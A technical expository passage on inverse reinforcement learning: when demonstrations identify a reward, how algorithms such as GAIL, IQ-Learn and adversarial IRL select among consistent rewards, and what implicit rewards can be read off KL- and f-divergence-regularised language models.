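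A second test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. The recovered reward still predicted investment in an environment where the productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the observed environments. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment made it possible to recover it exactly.

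### A flipped reward that almost fits

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can mislead an observer who has only a finite record. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrated this in 2024 with two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the regulariser is entropy with β = 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it slightly. Suppose the observer recovers the true reward with its sign flipped, so that the reward in state 1 is −1.

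The flipped reward fits the first demonstrator perfectly, because that demonstrator's actions have no consequences and it chooses at random under either reward. It also fits the second demonstrator almost perfectly. If action 0 in state 0 raises the probability by 0.01, the demonstrator takes it 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the flipped one. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 to tell the two rewards apart at two standard errors. Yet the rank condition holds for any nonzero increase.

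In a third environment, action 0 in state 1 leads to state 0, and every other choice leads to state 1. An agent trained on the flipped reward chooses to stay in state 1 36% of the time, compared with 66% for an agent trained on the true reward.

The paper reports a resulting loss of about 4.81 under the true reward, but the example as printed gives a discounted loss of about 1.13. The published figure matches a different third environment, where action 0 in state 1 stays in state 1 and every other state-action pair leads to state 0, with the true and flipped rewards exchanged. The correction does not affect the argument, because a loss of 1.13 is still more than three times that of an agent that picks actions at random.

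### Principal angles

The example fails because the two environments have nearly the same shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector from one space and a unit vector from the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those that gave the earlier angles.

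The smallest principal angle between two spaces of shaping terms is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second smallest, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size also shows how different the two environments are.

In the two-state example, removing the constants leaves one shaping direction per environment. This direction is (1, 3, −1, −3) in the original environment and (3, 1, −1, −3) when the actions in A are swapped. The cosine of the angle between them is 16/20, so θ₂ is about 37°. Swapping the actions in both states gives 53°. If the actions in A have swapped effects 1% of the time, θ₂ is 0.34°.

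Now suppose that each of two demonstrators falls short of the optimum by at most ε under the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on this reward in any environment loses at most

C ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

under the true reward. The constant C depends on the regulariser and can be very large, as the earlier comparison of Shannon and Tsallis entropy showed.

The proof is easiest to picture without the constants. The rewards that differ from the true one by shaping for the first environment form a line through the true reward, and the first demonstrator's near-optimality places the recovered reward in a narrow band around that line. The second demonstrator's near-optimality places it in a band around another line through the true reward, so it must lie where the two bands overlap. This overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost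 parallel it is long and thin, and its far end can be a long way from the true reward. The distance from the true reward to the far end is the half-width of a band divided by sin(θ₂/2), and the loss grows at most as the square of this distance.

Replacing the full swap in A with the 1% swap makes the bound about 11,000 times weaker, not counting any change in C.

An observer can compute the angles from estimated transition laws, and the error in the angles' sines is at most proportional to the error in those estimates. Rolland and colleagues had already suggested a safety margin for the rank test to allow for errors in the transition laws, but it does not protect against errors in the policies, which cause the problem in the flipped-reward example.

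### Transfer from a single demonstrator

Without prior knowledge of the reward, exact transfer from one demonstrator is impossible, but approximate transfer to similar environments is possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in a new environment by a constant times the larger of two terms. The first is proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality under the recovered reward. The second is D² sin²θ, where θ is the largest principal angle between the old and new transition laws and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible.

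This fits the formula for a shaping term under a changed transition law. If the new law P is close to the old law P₀, the misleading bonus γ(P − P₀)η is small unless the potential η is very large, which a finite D rules out.

### The windy gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-demonstrator result in a windy gridworld. Each environment has a fixed wind direction, so the wind is part of the transition law rather than the state. An action moves the agent to the intended cell, and the wind then pushes it one cell downwind with a probability called the wind strength. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength.

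The researchers tried wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations per demonstrator. They then trained agents on the recovered rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind. The other had no wind, but the actions were shifted so that each one moved the agent in a different direction from before.

Stronger wind made the demonstrators' environments differ more and increased θ₂. The recovered reward came closer to the true one, and the new agents lost less return in both test environments. The experiment supports the predicted trend, but it does not test whether the worst-case constant C is realistic.

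### Demonstrators that drop actions

These guarantees all assume a steep regulariser. Under such a regulariser, the feasible reward set of one demonstrator has n dimensions in an nk-dimensional space, so a second demonstrator in a different environment can reduce it to a line. With the squared norm, a second demonstrator may not narrow the set this far, because a demonstrator that uses one action per state has a feasible reward set with all nk dimensions.

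If the true reward lies strictly inside a demonstrator's feasible reward set, every unused action is worse than it needs to be for the demonstrator to avoid it. Every reward in some small ball around the true reward then leads to the same behaviour. If this holds for each of a finite number of demonstrators, every reward in the smallest of their balls fits all of them. Together they therefore cannot identify the reward up to a constant, even if their environments satisfy the rank condition.

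The feasible reward sets usually extend far beyond the ball, within which the remaining error would be small. Suppose one state has three actions with rewards 0, 0.5 and 3, and the regulariser is half the squared norm. The demonstrator always takes the third action, and would do so for any rewards where the third exceeds both others by at least 1. The table shows the behaviour predicted from three such rewards when the third action is unavailable.

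| Reward | Policy with all actions available | Policy with the third action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 3), the true reward | (0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (0.5, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0, −5, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The observer cannot even tell which of the two remaining actions the demonstrator prefers. Under entropy with β = 1, the demonstrator would take the three actions with probabilities 0.044, 0.073 and 0.883. The observer could then work out the gap of 0.5 from the ratio of the first two probabilities, and would correctly predict probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62 once the third action is blocked.

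Under the squared norm, more demonstrators of the same kind would not help, but one for whom the action is already blocked would. The gap between the first two actions is below 1, so this demonstrator uses both and reveals the gap exactly. The difficulty is finding environments in which the demonstrators use every action.

### Designing environments for unregularised demonstrators

An observer who can choose the environments can look for informative ones. Amin, Jiang and Singh showed in 2017, according to Villin and colleagues, that an observer who chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the demonstrator's full policy in each.

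An observer can learn more about the reward by choosing the environments. Suppose the rewards 0, 0.5 and 3 now belong to three outcomes, and the demonstrator has no regulariser. The observer offers it a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The demonstrator takes the lottery if 3q is greater than 0.5, so it switches at q = 1/6. By halving the interval of possible switching points with each new environment, the observer can locate this point to within 0.001 after ten environments. The switching point shows where the middle reward lies between the other two, but not the scale of the rewards, because doubling them changes none of the choices.

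This is consistent with the impossibility argument. After any finite number of environments, all the rewards in some ball around the true one still fit the observed behaviour, but the observer can make that ball as small as desired by choosing each environment based on the behaviour seen in earlier ones.

A demonstrator with the squared-norm penalty reveals even more when the two options are close. With q = 0.3, the lottery is worth 0.9 and the demonstrator takes it 70% of the time, so the observer can infer that the gap is exactly 0.4. One such environment gives an exact equation for the three rewards, including their scale.

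### Choosing environments actively under entropy

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing environments from a fixed list when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how informative an environment is by the curvature of the optimal regularised return, which is large when a small change to the weights would visibly change the demonstrator's behaviour.

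The method first cycles through all the environments until the estimated weights are reliable enough to guide the search. It then always picks the environment expected to give the most information about combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

After n rounds, the largest loss across the listed environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of listed environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate. For an environment not on the list, the bound has an additional term for reward components that none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations from the listed environments cannot reduce this term.

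The benefit depends on how varied the environments are. In one experiment with randomly generated environments, the observer could choose from ten that differed from each other to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments:

| Way of choosing environments | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Active, without the first phase | 0.126 |
| Active, both phases | 0.136 |
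| Cycling through the list | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.244 |

Active choice barely improved on cycling when all ten environments were about equally different from each other, with a loss of 0.029 compared with 0.032 for cycling, and it offered no advantage when they were all equivalent.

Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a navigation task with a list of 100 random mazes. Without the first phase, it needed only 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover this version. The version with both phases caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

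The active method often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the demonstrator wanders at random, and the observer can infer that all reachable cells have the same reward.

The method relies on the fact, described earlier, that under entropy the curvature at zero reward already shows which combinations of weights an environment can reveal. With the squared norm, this calculation would be misleading. In the example with three actions, where the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 3, the demonstrator uses only one action, so the curvature is zero and repeating the demonstration adds no information. The calculation at zero reward would wrongly suggest that the demonstrator's behaviour reveals every reward gap, because an agent with zero reward uses all three actions.

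## Which of the many consistent rewards do practical algorithms return?

Observing more environments narrows the feasible reward set, but most algorithms use data from one demonstrator in one environment and still return a single reward. The demonstrations alone can't select that reward, so many algorithms add a reward penalty, a convex function ψ(r) that is larger for some rewards than for others. Papers often call both ψ and the policy penalty Ω "convex regularisers", but Ω is an assumption about the demonstrator that determines which rewards fit, while ψ expresses the analyst's preference among rewards.

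### Adding a reward penalty

In the example with one state, two actions and rewards 0 and 2, the feasible rewards under entropy with β = 1 are all pairs with a gap of 2. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (−1, 1), which is the true reward up to a constant. Under half the squared norm, any gap of at least 1 is feasible, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (−½, ½), which has half the true gap. The result would be the same if the true gap were 1,000.

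Algorithms rarely compute the feasible set first. Instead they add ψ to the game between a reward and a learner, where μ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and μ′ the learner's:

minimise over r: ψ(r) + max over valid μ′ of [ rᵀ(μ′ − μ) − f(μ′) ].

With ψ(r) = α‖r‖², setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = (μ − μ′)/(2α).

The returned reward is thus proportional to the remaining difference between demonstrator and learner. Perfect imitation would make the reward zero, so the learner must imitate slightly imperfectly unless the demonstrator's behaviour is already optimal for a zero reward. The next table shows the trade-off in the one-state example.

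| α | Inferred gap, entropy | Learner's probability of the better action | Inferred gap, half the squared norm | Learner's probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Limit as α → 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

As α shrinks, the learner's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's under both regularisers, but only under entropy does the inferred gap approach the true one.

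### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed what the reward penalty means for the learner. They assumed an entropy regulariser and wrote the problem in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. The objective is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's, so the order of the two optimisations can be swapped. The best reward for a given μ′ then drops out, and the learner's problem becomes

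minimise over valid μ′: f(μ′) + ψ*(μ − μ′),

where ψ*(x) = max over r of rᵀx − ψ(r) is the convex conjugate of ψ. Choosing a reward penalty therefore amounts to choosing how to measure the distance between two occupancy measures.

If ψ is constant, the distance is infinite unless the two measures coincide, so the learner must match the demonstrator exactly. Ho and Ermon considered this impractical because a finite record omits most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid every omitted pair. If ψ is zero on a small class of rewards and infinite elsewhere, we get an entropy-regularised version of earlier apprenticeship-learning methods. These methods work in large environments but may imitate badly if no reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

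"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" uses a penalty that requires positive rewards and averages r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The penalty's conjugate is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the best possible classifier can tell two distributions apart. The algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier D to estimate the probability that a pair came from the learner, then improves the learner's policy with −log D as the reward.

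On nine simulated control tasks, the method usually imitated better than behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship-learning algorithms. But Ho and Ermon designed it to bypass recovering a reward, and the reward it ends with can be almost uninformative. They gave the entropy term a weight of zero in all tasks but one. Then, if the learner matches the expert perfectly, the classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere and every state-action pair has the same reward, log 2.

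A positive weight λ preserves some information. In the one-state example, the demonstrator takes the better action 88% of the time. With λ = 1, the inferred reward gap is 0.58 and the learner takes that action 64% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the learner takes it 84% of the time, but the gap is only 0.165. Dividing this gap by λ gives 1.65. As λ goes to zero, the ratio approaches 2, but the reward becomes flat.

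This formulation is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents it as background for imitation among several interacting agents.

### IQ-Learn and its successors

Training a reward and a policy against each other is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by learning a single function Q(s,a). With entropy regularisation, Q determines both the softmax policy and the reward, so the problem becomes a single maximisation over Q, which is concave when states and actions are finite.

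They also matched common reward penalties to distances. A bound on the size of the reward corresponds to the total variation distance, a limit on how quickly the reward can change between nearby state-action pairs corresponds to the Wasserstein-1 distance, and a squared penalty corresponds to the χ² divergence. A strongly convex penalty makes the returned reward unique, but the same demonstrations would yield a different reward under another penalty.

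IQ-Learn averages its squared penalty over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. In the one-state entropy example, the feasible reward with the smallest penalty is then (−1.76, 0.24), which still has the correct gap. The squared-norm demonstrator never takes the first action, so the average excludes that action's reward. All rewards (x, 0) with x ≤ −1 then tie for the smallest penalty, so the penalty no longer determines a single reward. IQ-Learn assumes entropy, which rules out such demonstrators, but an action missing from a finite set of demonstrations also has no weight in the estimated penalty.

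Garg and colleagues report that their method, given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, achieved a return of 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for generative adversarial imitation learning. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the learned reward would predict behaviour in another environment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the transition law and so do not transfer easily. The penalty explains part of this dependence, because the shaped version of a reward with the smallest penalty changes with the transition law.

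Later methods changed the penalty. *LS-IQ* (2023) uses one that corresponds to a χ² divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's. According to *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025), this penalty pulls rewards towards fixed targets, such as +1 for the demonstrator's pairs and −1 for the learner's. RIZE lets both targets adapt during training. Each target moves towards the average reward of its own set of pairs, so the penalty approaches the variance of the reward within each set and favours rewards that vary little there.

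Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Of the four methods compared, only RIZE reached the demonstrator's level on the humanoid task, and three demonstrations were enough. With ten demonstrations, the average rewards of the demonstrator and the learner stabilised. Similar averages suggest successful imitation, but they don't validate the reward, since two agents with the same occupancy measure have the same average under any reward. This line of work has mainly improved imitation from few demonstrations.

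### An adversarial method for other regularisers

These methods all assume entropy. Jeon and colleagues extended adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an entropy-based method by Fu, Luo and Levine, to other policy regularisers. Their algorithm aims for the gradient reward t, which depends only on the demonstrator's policy and the penalty. The classifier estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator as

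D(s,a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(s,a) − t′(s,a)))),

where t′ is the gradient reward of the learner's current policy and r is the reward that the algorithm trains. The best possible classifier outputs μ/(μ + μ′). Solving for r gives

r(s,a) = t′(s,a) + log( μ(s,a)/μ′(s,a) ).

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the logarithm is zero and t′ equals t, so r = t.

Jeon and colleagues describe each policy update as a compromise between approaching the demonstrator and staying close to the current policy. Their derivation omits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new occupancy measure from the current one, a term that pushes the update away from the current policy. With one state and an entropy weight of 1, this term exactly cancels the incentive to stay close.

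Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee in realistic cases. At each step, their method targets a policy between the current one and an estimate of the demonstrator's, and explicitly controls the step size. It did better in 30 of 32 MuJoCo configurations. Its reward still has the form of the gradient reward, so the selection rule is the same.

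### Experiments with five regularisers

Jeon and colleagues compared two ways of representing the reward. One is an ordinary neural network with unrestricted outputs. The other is a network with the structure of the gradient reward. Its softmax layer produces action probabilities, a fixed formula turns them into slopes of the penalty, and the network adds a number for each state.

The first test was a bandit problem with four actions. A dense demonstrator chose the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a sparse one with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The regularisers were Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy and the exponential, cosine and sine penalties. For the dense demonstrator, both networks recovered the target reward t. For the sparse one, the ordinary network failed to recover the rewards of the two unused actions. Jeon and colleagues reported that the structured network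 recovered all four, and concluded that correct rewards require the structured network.

The second test, Bermuda World, is a plane on which an agent moves in one of eight directions. The demonstrator heads for one of three targets, favouring nearby ones, and the algorithm received 1,000 of its demonstrations. Both networks imitated the demonstrator about equally well, but agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards matched it more closely when the rewards came from the structured network. Regularisers with a weight above 1 also led to better rewards.

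The third test used four MuJoCo tasks, 100 demonstrations and Tsallis entropy with q = 1, 1.5 and 2. The learners reached the demonstrator's score in every task except Ant, which involves a four-legged robot. In Ant, the ordinary network did much better than the structured one. In most cases, q = 2 produced the policies closest to the demonstrator's, even when closeness was measured with the divergences for q = 1 and q = 1.5.

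The learned rewards were less successful. When new agents trained on them, the agents' divergence from the demonstrator did not fall properly. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to probability densities, which have no upper limit, unlike the probabilities of discrete actions, which never exceed 1, and can therefore make training erratic.

The small regularisation weights, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, may also have contributed. Under Shannon entropy, the target reward is the weight times the log-density, so a difference of 10 in log-density changes the reward by at most 0.001. Small classifier errors could easily exceed this. During imitation, the classifier keeps correcting the learner, but a new agent trains only on the final reward.

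### What "correct" means for the sparse bandit

For the two unused actions, the target reward is only one of infinitely many equally good answers. With half the squared norm, which differs from the paper's Tsallis penalty only in scale and a constant, the target is about

(−0.28, −0.28, 0.06, 0.39).

If the last two entries stay fixed, each of the first two can take any value of −0.28 or less. In the target, both are −0.28.

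The structured network gives the unused actions the highest reward that fits the behaviour, −0.28, because its design rules out anything lower. It adds a number for the state to a softmax output. The used actions fix that number at −0.28, and the softmax output cannot be negative. An ordinary network that returned −5 for both unused actions would explain the behaviour equally well but fail by the paper's standard.

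If the two used actions became unavailable, the target reward would imply that the other two are equally likely, which the demonstrations do not support.

Under Shannon entropy, no finite reward fits the sparse demonstrator, because the target for an action it never takes is log 0. A softmax output is always positive, so the structured network returns a large negative number for that action, whose size depends on when training stops.

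Bermuda World has the same problem in every state, because its demonstrator uses at most three of the eight directions. The retraining test there can still show whether a learned reward leads to the right behaviour, but not which feasible reward is the true one. The structured network's better result is evidence that its rewards were closer to being feasible.

### Normalisation and least squares

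Some methods state their selection rule explicitly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes entropy regularisation and requires a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state to equal a number the analyst chooses. Putting all the weight on one action, called the anchor, fixes that action's reward. Economists often set the reward of a "do nothing" action to zero in this way. Equal weights fix the simple average of the actions' rewards. If a separate dataset records outcomes under the demonstrator's policy, the analyst can instead weight the actions by that policy and set the average reward in each state to the average outcome observed there.

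Belomestny and colleagues choose the shaped version of the reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by the long-run share of time the demonstrator spends there. They state that this rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. As the weight on its squared penalty shrinks, IQ-Learn approaches the same choice, except that it uses discounted time.

In the two-state example, let the true reward be 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1/2, the entropy regulariser and β = 1. The last column shows how often an agent trained on each reward goes from A to B after the two actions in A swap effects.

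| Selection rule | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) | A to B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move" has reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 59% |
| "Stay" has reward 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 13% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 46% |
| Least squares | −0.45 | −0.26 | 0.36 | −0.83 | 49% |

The four rewards differ only by shaping. Only the first rule returns the true reward, because its assumption about "move" happens to be true. Anchoring "stay" instead gives the worst prediction.

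A normalisation becomes a factual claim about the reward once the transition law or the discount factor changes. It also leaves more of the reward undetermined when the demonstrator is sparse. With n states, one equation per state can remove at most n dimensions from the feasible reward set, so at least as many dimensions remain as there are unused state-action pairs.

### Sparsity and rank priors

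Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use assumptions about the reward's structure to choose among the consistent rewards. They study entropy-regularised demonstrators with a finite horizon and a reward that can change over time. Their first method chooses the reward that changes least often. Their second looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. It arranges the rewards at all time steps in a matrix and uses a convex approximation to seek a matrix of low rank.

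Assuming that the reward changes only a few times adds information because the demonstrator's policy usually varies as the final step approaches. A reward that stays constant over several steps must be consistent with several different policies, which rules out many shaping terms. Shehab and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest number of changes exactly, in polynomial time.

In a gridworld with 25 cells and 50 time steps, the algorithm found all five changes in the reward when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only 1.1 on average. The rule therefore returns a simpler reward than the true one when data are scarce.

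The low-rank rule was tested on transfer to two altered gridworlds, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The score was the log-likelihood of behaviour generated from the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the policy | Barriers | Hard-to-leave cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Best competing learned reward | −1.324 | −1.278 |

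The low-rank reward came close to the true reward in both, but the true reward in this test combined just two features, so the rule's assumption held by design.

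## What reward can be read off a language model trained to stay close to a reference model?

Analysts have to guess the regulariser for human demonstrators, but they often know it for language models because developers write it into the training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce responses with high reward and penalise it for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. An analyst can treat the trained model as the demonstrator and ask which rewards make it optimal.

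An analyst who has the model's weights can also compute the probability of any response directly. For example, they can compute a log-probability of −100 for a response that has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ and would practically never appear in a sample. The analyst can therefore know the policy exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrators are human.

### One prompt and one response

In the simplest description, the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode ends after the response. There is no next state, so the shaping term η(s) − γE[η(s′)] reduces to η(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

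The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This is the relative-entropy penalty, which is steep as long as the reference gives every response positive probability. The optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

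The first term is the implicit reward. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the trained model gives each a probability of 0.5. The implicit rewards are −0.59 and 1.61, so the second response's reward is higher by 2.2. An analyst without the reference model would see two equally likely responses and could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the reference model.

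*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Developers usually fit one to people's comparisons of pairs of responses. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Direct preference optimisation replaces r with the implicit reward and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. The term β log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

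For the same reason, comparisons never reveal the prompt constant, so the implicit reward can rank two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

Even the sign of the implicit reward is uninformative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that the average implicit reward over the reference model's responses equals −β times the KL divergence of the reference from the trained model. This average starts at zero and must fall as the two models diverge. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, and the implicit reward then falls on average even for those. At the optimum, the reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), so the fall is not evidence that the preferred responses have low reward.

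### Penalties built from other convex functions

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended the method to f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Their optimality condition is

r(x,y) = β f′( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − w(x,y),

where λ(x) is a constant for the prompt and w(x,y) ≥ 0 is zero for every response that the model uses. These are the subgradient, shaping term and deduction of the general characterisation.

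Wang and colleagues prove that the deductions vanish if the reference gives every response positive probability, f′ is invertible, and zero lies outside the domain of f′. For a convex f, the last condition must mean that f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u = π/π_ref goes to zero, because if f′ were only undefined at zero, the trained model could still give some responses zero probability. The table sorts the common choices of f.

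| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f′ near zero | Reward identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as usually applied | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | yes |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | −1 | not always |
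| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | −½ or ½ | −½ | no |

With a uniform reference, the α-divergence with α = 1/2 equals the Tsallis penalty with q = 1/2, up to scale and a constant. Total variation reveals the least about the reward. For two responses, each with reference probability 1/2, and β = 1, the model matches the reference if the difference in reward is below 1 and always gives the better response if it is above 1.

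Wang and colleagues also give a solution in which a normalising factor Z(x) multiplies the ratio inside f′. This solution is correct only for the usual KL penalty. For other penalties, the normalisation enters as the additive constant λ(x), as in their proof.

### The chi-squared penalty

Take two responses, a reference of ½ each, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and β = 1. If p is the probability of the better response, the model maximises, apart from a constant,

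gap · p − ½(2p − 1)².

The best probability for the better response is p = ½ + gap/4, which reaches 1 at a gap of 2. At that gap and above, the worse response has probability zero, so gaps of 2 and 200 lead to the same model. The squared norm fails in the same way, because with a uniform reference the chi-squared penalty is a multiple of the squared norm plus a constant.

With more responses and any reference model, the trained model first drops a response when that response's reward is β below the average reward of the reference model's responses. Developers often set β to 0.1 or less, so the penalty could hide the rewards of many mediocre responses as well as terrible ones.

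The same limit would impair training on comparisons. In the two-response example, the implicit gap is 4p − 2, which is at most 2, so the fitted model could never predict that people choose the better response more than σ(2) ≈ 88% of the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted the chi-squared penalty for another reason. Under the KL penalty, the ratio π/π_ref can grow exponentially with the reward, so a single overestimated reward can take over the model. The chi-squared penalty allows only linear growth. Since it can also remove responses altogether, they added a KL term:

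f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z.

Then f′(z) = z + log z, which goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero. The reward is β(z + log z) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The next table gives the probability of the worse response in the two-response example.

| Gap in reward | KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.087 |
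| 10 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0.00034 |

Huang and colleagues show that their performance guarantees hold for any positive weight up to 1 on the KL term. Any positive weight also makes the reward identifiable, as does adding a small entropy term to the squared norm. With a very small weight, however, an analyst could recover large reward gaps only if the model had learned tiny probabilities accurately.

### Experiments with different penalties

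Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They measured the entropy of the model's responses and its alignment accuracy, which is apparently the share of test comparisons in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 |
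| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 |

All six penalties identify the reward in theory, yet the forward KL version does little better than guessing. The theorem covers only an exactly optimal model and doesn't guarantee that training produces one. Accuracy also tests only the order of the implicit rewards. Because f′ is increasing, any of these formulas would rank two responses the same way for a given model if the reference model makes them equally likely, so accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps between rewards are the right size.

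Huang and colleagues compared their mixed penalty with direct preference optimisation on summaries of Reddit posts, using a smaller Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared plus KL | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
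| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two perform equally well under the standard setting in the first row, but the mixed penalty does much better with weak regularisation or long training. This supports the claim that the penalty limits the damage from wrong reward estimates, but it isn't evidence that the estimates themselves are better.

### Token by token

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the description by Rafailov and colleagues, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends it. There is no discounting, and the value of a finished text is zero. Under the KL penalty,

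β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text with the new token. The implicit reward of a token is thus the true reward plus a shaping term. Over a whole response the values cancel in pairs, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The total is identifiable up to a prompt constant, but its division among the tokens is not.

For example, suppose the first token is a or b. The response ends after b, and after a the model adds c or d. The reference model gives each option at each step probability ½. The only reward is 2, for writing c, and β = 1.

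| Token | Trained model's probability | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.81 | 0 | 0.48 |
| b | 0.19 | 0 | −0.95 |
| c after a | 0.88 | 2 | 0.57 |
| d after a | 0.12 | 0 | −1.43 |

The implicit reward credits a for making c possible. The three complete responses total 1.05, −0.95 and −0.95, each 0.95 below the true total.

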